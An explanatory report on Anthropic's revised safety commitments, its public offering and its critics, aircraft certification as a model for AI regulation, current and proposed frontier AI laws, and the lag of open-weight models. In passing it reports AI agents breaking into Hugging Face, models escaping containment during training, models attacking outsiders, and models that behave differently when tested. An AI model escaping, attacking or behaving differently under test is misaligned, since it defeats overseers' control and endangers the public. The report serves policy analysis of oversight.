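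Anthropic's safety commitments now depend more openly on what its competitors do. It will keep its existing third-level safeguards regardless, and it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. But it promises some stronger measures, such as security against theft by foreign governments, only if other companies adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

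In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, too, a leader that can see its rivals takes more precautions the further ahead it is. The model also suggests that Anthropic gave up a way to make its rivals more careful. A team certain to take full precautions has that effect on its rival, but a team that will relax whenever its rival does loses it. Matching rivals' precautions can still work if each company can check what the others are doing, which is a good reason to want evaluators inside all of them.

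Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it. They thought it was better to be honest than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken, and they valued the new reports. But they also thought that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have promised a minimum of staff or money for its safety goals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has neglected present harms in favour of distant catastrophes since its first policy, and is now dropping a "veneer of safety".

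### From the June warning to the September essay

In June 2026, Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement and called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes. The same month, it released Claude Fable 5, which was significantly more capable than its earlier public models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog techtrenches.dev, noted that Anthropic's pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and called it "a pledge that never has to be kept". That was a fair description of the risk to Anthropic, though some developer has to be the first to call for a general agreement.

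In July, Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The statement said that society might need the option to buy time, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

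Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. In The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he says that many people at OpenAI haven't grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understand them well but feel they must race because someone less careful would otherwise win. He called this a "hubristic gamble". According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek news report, he considered Anthropic's efforts sincere but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. If he is right about the two workforces, the companies are moving at fairly similar speeds even though Anthropic's staff understand the stakes much better.

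Samuel Marks, who still works on safety at Anthropic, also blamed the belief that rivals are less responsible, along with commercial incentives. Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, says in the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) that many safety researchers feel they can either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm.

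The belief that rivals would be worse may be correct, but it is still dangerous, because in Tan's model of competing AI developers, a developer that trusts itself more than its rival deploys sooner. OpenAI's founders held a similar belief about Google.

Amodei answered within days that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In his September 12 essay, he wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet. He also noted that Anthropic had had similar, though less severe, incidents.

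He proposed three steps. Anthropic committed itself to the first, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with desks, badges and company laptops. They would publish their findings, and Anthropic could remove sensitive passages but would otherwise have no editorial control. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

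Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that Amodei would slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. He would protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. But he estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. American companies could use up the whole lead and still have less time than he wants unless China also slowed down, and he is sceptical that it would.

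### What caution has cost Anthropic

In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine things that seemed to contradict Anthropic's reputation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list and Amodei's full reply. Calvin pointed to deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research and the weaker scaling policy. Anthropic had also told Congress that its models' attacks on outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not of bad goals, and later retreated from that claim. Calvin also criticised Anthropic's draft federal bill and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

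Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. He defended the changes to the scaling policy, saying they gave Anthropic flexibility. He accepted responsibility for the letter, the remark and the handling of the bill, which he said could have gone better. Then he gave his own list of choices that he said had made people safer and lost Anthropic money or influence.

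The most telling example is Claude Mythos. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but delayed their general release until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners, who could use them to repair their own systems. Amodei estimates that the delay used up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic also refused to remove some restrictions on military use of its models, and was still in a legal battle with the White House over this in November, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Amodei supported limits on chip sales to China despite objections from companies that Anthropic depends on, and argued in June that the government should have the power to block dangerous models.

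These choices are good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. The choices are weaker evidence that Anthropic would give up its place at the frontier. It restricted Mythos after building it, and for those months its own staff and partners had the model while the public didn't. None of the choices required Anthropic to stop developing a more capable successor.

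### Going public

A company that sells shares to the public must tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic's October filing has 93 pages of such risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, giving the company an advantage. Amodei writes in his essay that the same process could outrun human control. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the advantage gives Anthropic a financial reason to speed up a process it says it wants to slow down.

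Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19, in the largest public offering ever. Like OpenAI's business, it is a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, appoints four of its seven directors. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could therefore join forces against the trustees in a dispute, for example over delaying a model for more tests.

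At OpenAI in 2023, staff with valuable shares helped defeat a board that had full legal authority. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold equity worth an estimated $232 billion, and each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of theirs, though the pledge is unenforceable. Many of the staff joined because they worry about safety, so they might well side with the trustees in a dispute, but this has not been tested.

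Amodei promised at the opening of trading that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. In a television interview that day, he compared AI development to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. He said Anthropic's approach was perhaps to drive at 90 and work out how to do that safely. That would still be 50 percent faster than the old speed. A few days earlier, METR had estimated in a report that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous year's rate.

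### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

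The signatories include Nobel laureates, Harvard law professors and the physicist Max Tegmark, who said that Anthropic's leaders talk publicly about extinction while privately boasting to investors about self-improving AI. Nate Soares, who wants everyone to stop building superintelligence, signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that they all saw the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation is better than it deserves, but they are unlikely to agree on what it should do instead.

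The factual charges are mostly accurate. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and presented self-improvement to investors as a strength. The word "quietly" is unfair, at least for February's changes, because Anthropic announced them and explained its reasons at length. The lobbying charge is harder to judge without knowing which clauses Anthropic opposed and why.

Tegmark also chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index had given Anthropic the highest grade of nine companies that summer. That grade was only a C+, so Anthropic could be the most careful developer of the nine and still not be careful enough. The ranking matters to someone deciding where to work, but the low grade matters more in deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence now.

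Anthropic didn't immediately answer The National's request for comment on the statement. Amodei had already covered many of the same charges in his reply to Calvin, and in his next essay, on November 30, he addressed the central charge by announcing a delay.

Before that, on November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These were far more powerful than the public models, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix this, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might slow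 down or hold back.

Anthropic's answer is right about internal use, because a model that nobody outside the company can use may still escape, sabotage research or help build a more dangerous successor. The report is also evidence against blaming the danger on one company's culture, since people at two companies with different reputations had come to fear much the same thing.

### Six weeks

Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by then. No particular incident prompted the delay, whereas both of OpenAI's pauses followed containment failures. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors.

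A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, so it could be a real sacrifice. It is also the first of Anthropic's costly choices to postpone training a more capable model rather than releasing one. But the critic at techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October filing. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

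Anthropic has behaved differently from its rivals when that meant losing customers or a few months, and another company in its place might not have held Mythos back. But it has behaved much more like them when a choice could lose it its position near the front, and has said that it must. Amodei wrote in the November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But people who have staked their careers and fortunes on the belief that it can be built safely will find it hard to change their minds, however honest they are.

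Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is a great company if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's conduct how hard the problems are, but evaluators with the same access as employees may soon be able to check whether Anthropic really holds off on the training run until January, and what it has fixed by the time the run starts.

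## Aircraft certification as a model for AI rules

Anthropic and its rivals each decide for themselves when their safety work is good enough to proceed. Aircraft manufacturers in the United States can't do that, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an airliner may carry passengers and holds every manufacturer to the same standards. In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that governments treat frontier models in much the same way.

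### How aviation made the manufacturer matter less

Before a manufacturer can sell a new airliner, the FAA has to approve the design by issuing a type certificate. For a large airliner, the manufacturer has to show that no single fault could destroy the aircraft, and that combinations of faults would do so less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the known failure rates of the parts and support it with tests. The result resembles a safety case, except that the regulator sets the standard and can reject the argument. Even test flights need the FAA's permission and have to take place over water or thinly populated land.

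The FAA also inspects the factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate. Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer has to report certain dangerous faults within 24 hours. Pilots can report their own mistakes through a confidential scheme that NASA runs. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents to find their causes and how to prevent more. The FAA can then order every airline to make a repair, or ground a whole fleet. In 1979, the FAA grounded America's DC-10s for about five weeks after one lost an engine in Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people.

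Flying has become far safer over the same period. *Airline safety* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT, compared the risk to airline passengers worldwide with that in earlier decades.

| Period | Passengers boarding per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

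The risk fell by a factor of about 39. Certification wasn't the only reason, because engines, radar, cockpit warnings and pilot training also improved, though regulators made many of those improvements compulsory. The risk was still more than 30 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest, although airlines everywhere fly mostly Boeing and Airbus aircraft. So aviation safety now depends less on who builds the aircraft, but it still depends on who operates and supervises them.

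### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 because airlines were ordering a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours. Software that relies on one sensor will go wrong about that often, but software that requires two independent sensors to agree will go wrong about once in ten billion hours. Boeing did not rate a false activation as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. According to a 2020 US House committee investigation, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had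 called the result catastrophic.

The FAA might have caught this, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. In a survey that year, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did this work reported signs of undue pressure.

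Boeing also had a commercial reason to disclose little about MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had given the FAA staff who decided on training a misleading account of how MCAS worked, and in 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor reading made MCAS force the nose down repeatedly. The FAA sent pilots instructions but let the aircraft keep flying, even though its own analysis suggested that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA followed two days later and kept the MAX out of service for 20 months.

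Boeing's choices could affect passengers' safety in this way because the FAA relied so heavily on Boeing to check its own work. The FAA had legal authority, decades of experience and a well-understood engineering problem. A new AI regulator would have less authority and experience, would face a problem that is less well understood, and would probably be tempted to delegate even more.

The system did eventually work, but only after 346 people had died. Investigators found the cause, and the FAA required MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and required pilots to train for an MCAS failure.

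### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that cars, aircraft and drugs are the best comparison for AI at its present stage, because they are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought it was too early for detailed rules because nobody knew how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

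Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of any model whose risks were unacceptable. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

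The detailed version, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk reports, test its best models, question its staff and publish their conclusions. Anthropic worries that companies would hire whichever evaluator was least demanding, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. This would remove one weakness that the MAX exposed, because an evaluator who doesn't depend on a developer for the next contract has less to fear from reporting an unwelcome finding.

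However, the FAA has to approve an aircraft design before anyone can sell it, while Anthropic's framework doesn't require an agency to approve each model before its release. Developers would publish their own assessments, evaluators would review these regularly, and the agency could step in if the paperwork was missing, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or someone found a significant risk of catastrophe. One of the options would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. It would therefore fall mostly to evaluators and officials to show that a model is unsafe, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe.

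### What carries over to AI

| Part of the aviation system | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| The same rules for every manufacturer | Yes, for developers within the government's reach |
| Compulsory incident reports | Yes, because developers make similar mistakes |
| Independent accident investigation | Yes, if investigators can see logs and training records |
| Power to ground a fleet | Yes for models on a company's own servers, no for copies that people have downloaded |
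| Testing before sale | Partly, because models can recognise tests and can do harm before their release |
| A numerical safety standard | Not yet, because nobody can calculate how often a model will fail |
| Learning from crashes | Only from disasters that society survives |

Incident reporting is probably the easiest part to copy. The testing company Irregular accidentally gave internet access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A rule that spread news of the first mistake quickly might have prevented a repeat.

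The hardest part of aircraft certification to copy is the standard of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate that figure because they know how metal cracks and how often valves stick. With an AI model, they have to rely mostly on tests. If a model passes 10,000 tests without failing, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it fails less than about 0.03% of the time. A model used a million times a day could still fail 300 times a day. This also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Some models seem to behave differently when a situation looks like a test, a problem that doesn't arise with aircraft.

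Aircraft also stay much the same after certification. The MAX took about six years from launch to approval, and airlines will fly it for decades. AI developers release new models every few months and often change the tools existing models can use, so a review could be out of date before it was finished.

Checking a model only at release may also be too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and another of its models reached the internet during training. The closest equivalent to an earlier check in aviation is the permission a prototype needs before its first test flight. For AI, that would mean a check before a large training run or before staff start using a model.

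Most importantly, aviation became safe partly by learning from accidents. Society survived each crash, and engineers could study the wreckage. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first failure of a superintelligence would leave nobody to investigate, and if they are right, this part of the model doesn't apply. Amodei accepts a version of this point. He thinks the most powerful systems may soon be less like aircraft and more like nuclear weapons material, and may then need stricter rules. His proposal is therefore reasonable for AI that could cause harm on the scale of a plane crash, but it gives little reassurance about superintelligence.

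The same month, the United States did something close to grounding an aircraft. On June 12 the government used export controls to make Anthropic halt access to two models, and it lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, and argued that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to the whole industry. The government could already stop a model, but there was no agreed test for when it should, and the two sides then began work on a common method for judging such flaws.

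### How existing rules compare

Several governments already have rules for frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, found that the strictest American bills have failed and that states have instead passed more modest laws that match what the industry already does.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Models used only inside the company | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
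|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Mostly outside the Act | The European Commission's AI Office, and often outside evaluators under the code of practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Covered through risk summaries sent to the state | State officials, with no compulsory outside audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
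| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Covered in much the same way | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Covered during training and deployment | An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board | No legal penalty |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, the closest equivalent in these four sets of rules to the FAA's power to ground a fleet. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security,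 and Meta refused. The code also asks signatories to assess risks while developing a model, which fills part of the gap left by the Act.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* adds that they must share internal risk assessments with the state in confidence. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law.

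The state laws should bring careless developers somewhat closer to careful ones, because everyone now has to publish a framework and follow it, but they do little to raise the standard of the best developers. The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which would do little to deter a company that risked losing its lead over competitors. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion.

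None of these four sets of rules creates an independent accident investigator, and none requires a regulator to approve a model before its release.

The White House accord has even less legal force, but it covers things the state laws leave out. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

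A former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies criticizes the accord more harshly in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official points out that the signatories only "believe" that companies "should" have the four layers, and that the one thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly. The official's own agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable by law, but nothing in the accord would make it any of these.

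It has become a little more definite since then. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company will also "aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether the companies meet these dates. But each company picks its own auditor, and no one has to publish the auditor's findings.

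### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a long draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. After heavy criticism, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It is closer to the aviation model than any rule now in force.

The Act would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, to hire a licensed verifier. A verifier who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, or for renewable periods of 90 days after a fuller finding. Defying such an order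 could cost $10 million a day.

Verifiers would have a reason to be strict that Boeing's employees lacked. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had warned the developer and been ignored.

The bill's safety standard is much looser than aviation's, though. Under the bill, protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. A developer that sincerely expected its model to cure cancer could therefore justify a risk that no aircraft regulator would accept. The bill also lets officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. If better methods let developers train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of that computing power, the model would fall outside the rules, and only Congress could extend them to cover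 it.

In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

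Many people who usually favour Anthropic's positions were angry about the draft bill, and Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects their reactions. Nathan Calvin objected that it would require the judge to consider a suspension's harm to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. Alex Bores found the draft weaker in places than existing state laws, some of which it would override. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it pretty reasonable overall but noted that it would not license auditors, who might then compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

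The 737 MAX suggests that the critics are right about the threshold. Either crash killed more than 50 people, so the main difficulty is imminence rather than the number of deaths. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there would be perhaps 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. A manufacturer's lawyers could easily have argued that none of those was imminent, but the second crash came just over four months after the first. Regulators need to be able to act on a serious risk before anyone can show that disaster is close.

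Bullock also gave the best defence of Anthropic's caution, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a broad power to shut models down. This worry had a basis, since the Trump administration had already barred Anthropic from the Pentagon and halted its models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in being hard to shut down, and readers can't tell from the draft which concern mattered more. A right to appeal in court would protect companies against abuse without making the regulator wait until a disaster is imminent.

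Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, agreed that parts of the draft needed work. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino said the company will make it clearer that states can still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He added that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass a bill unless it limits state or federal regulation.

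The aviation model gives some support to a single national rule, since nobody thinks fifty states should each certify the same airliner. But states can sensibly leave certification to the FAA only because the FAA has real powers. Trahan seems to have moved in this direction. On November 19 she outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not endorsed the changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

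Other proposals differ mostly in how much power they give officials. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government access to frontier models before their release but no power to block them. Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency shutdowns, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence.

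Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they will have only 56 of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and far fewer than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Trump has also resisted anything that might slow the industry.

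### Capture, ignorance and foreign rivals

Large companies can use regulation to their advantage. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies could use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The companies have the means to do this, and Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

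The proposals here do little to keep out small competitors, because most of their costs fall on companies that already spend a billion dollars or more on AI. Weak supervision of those large companies seems the bigger danger, and is closer to what happened with Boeing, where the regulator came to depend on the company. Licensing evaluators, assigning them at random, and paying them from a common fund would help.

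Regulators also know less about AI than developers do. Amodei concedes this and adds that Anthropic's own voluntary rules have sometimes required a lot of work on things that turned out not to matter, while missing some of the biggest risks. The methods a regulator would need barely exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a similar proposal from OpenAI and found that the proposal described the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and evaluators that everything else would depend on.

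But a regulator doesn't have to know more than a developer to be useful. METR has far fewer staff than Anthropic, yet its access to internal data and employees let it find an important understatement in one of Anthropic's public reports. A regulator with similar access and the power to refuse approval could insist that the developer explain itself adequately. This is a strong argument for starting with access and incident reports, which also supply the knowledge needed to write better standards.

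Foreign rivals are a harder problem. Aviation regulators deal with them by controlling access to their markets. China approved its own airliner, the C919, in 2022, but airlines in Europe can't fly it until Europe's regulator approves it too. In 2025 that regulator expected to need another three to six years. Amodei hopes for something similar in AI. Democracies would agree on compatible safety rules and share advanced chips among themselves while denying them to outsiders, to give other countries a reason to join. But AI models are harder to keep out of a country than passenger aircraft, which have to land there to do business. A model can cause harm in a country whose regulator has never reviewed it, especially if anyone can download a copy.

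A national regulator also has to decide how much of its country's lead to give up. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A three-month review before release would lose them customers, but it wouldn't have to slow their research, because they could keep using the model themselves. A three-month review before internal use would address more of the danger, since models have already escaped during training and testing, but each review could use up a quarter to a half of the lead.

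## Developers behind the leaders: Chinese and open-weight models

Even a strict US regulator couldn't stop other developers from matching the leading American companies' capabilities a few months later. Many of those developers are Chinese, and several let anyone download their models. If one of them is careless, the leading companies' precautions may only delay harm.

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, described two ways this could go badly. A very large number of people might become able to build dangerous AGI before anyone could build it safely. Or somebody might build safe AGI first, only to find that it couldn't protect people from the unsafe AGI that others built soon afterwards. Bergal thought that the spread of dangerous AGI was particularly likely if:

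- safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI;
- progress depends more on software than on computing power;
- individuals' computing power grows quickly, and unsafe AGI takes only a fairly simple extension of existing methods;
- organisations can't keep their software secret for long, because of poor security or because outsiders go as far as extorting researchers.

The items on difficulty and secrecy look right so far. The one on computing power is more doubtful, because the best open-weight models still need far more of it than most individuals own.

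Suppose the first developer's AI is perfectly safe, and 20 other developers follow, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 33%, and the first AI's own safety does not lower it. If that AI can also prevent nine in ten of those catastrophes, the chance falls to 4%.

### How far behind the followers are

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that it was about three months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The first publicly available closed model to match Kimi's score on a general capability index was Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days earlier. By the same method, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

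The figure depends a good deal on when the lag is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Counting from public release also makes the lag look shorter than it is. Ergo matched Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, but Anthropic already had models of roughly that class in February. Counting from February puts Ergo closer to ten months behind.

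*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates a longer lag in cybersecurity. Epoch AI, the research group where Lee and Barry work, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale. Most of these measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The best open-weight model on the scale in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

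The two estimates cover different skills and different models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch's estimate. Hacking ability also jumped with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced in April 2026 and was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's scale. An open model that falls slightly short of Mythos Preview matches only models from before the jump, so a small difference in skill can add months to the measured lag.

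Other measurements vary about as much. Edwards and Emberson (2026) averaged the gap on Epoch's general index from January to May in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found a longer lag when it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Straits Times reported CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3 in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

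| Estimate from | Open-weight model | Skills compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

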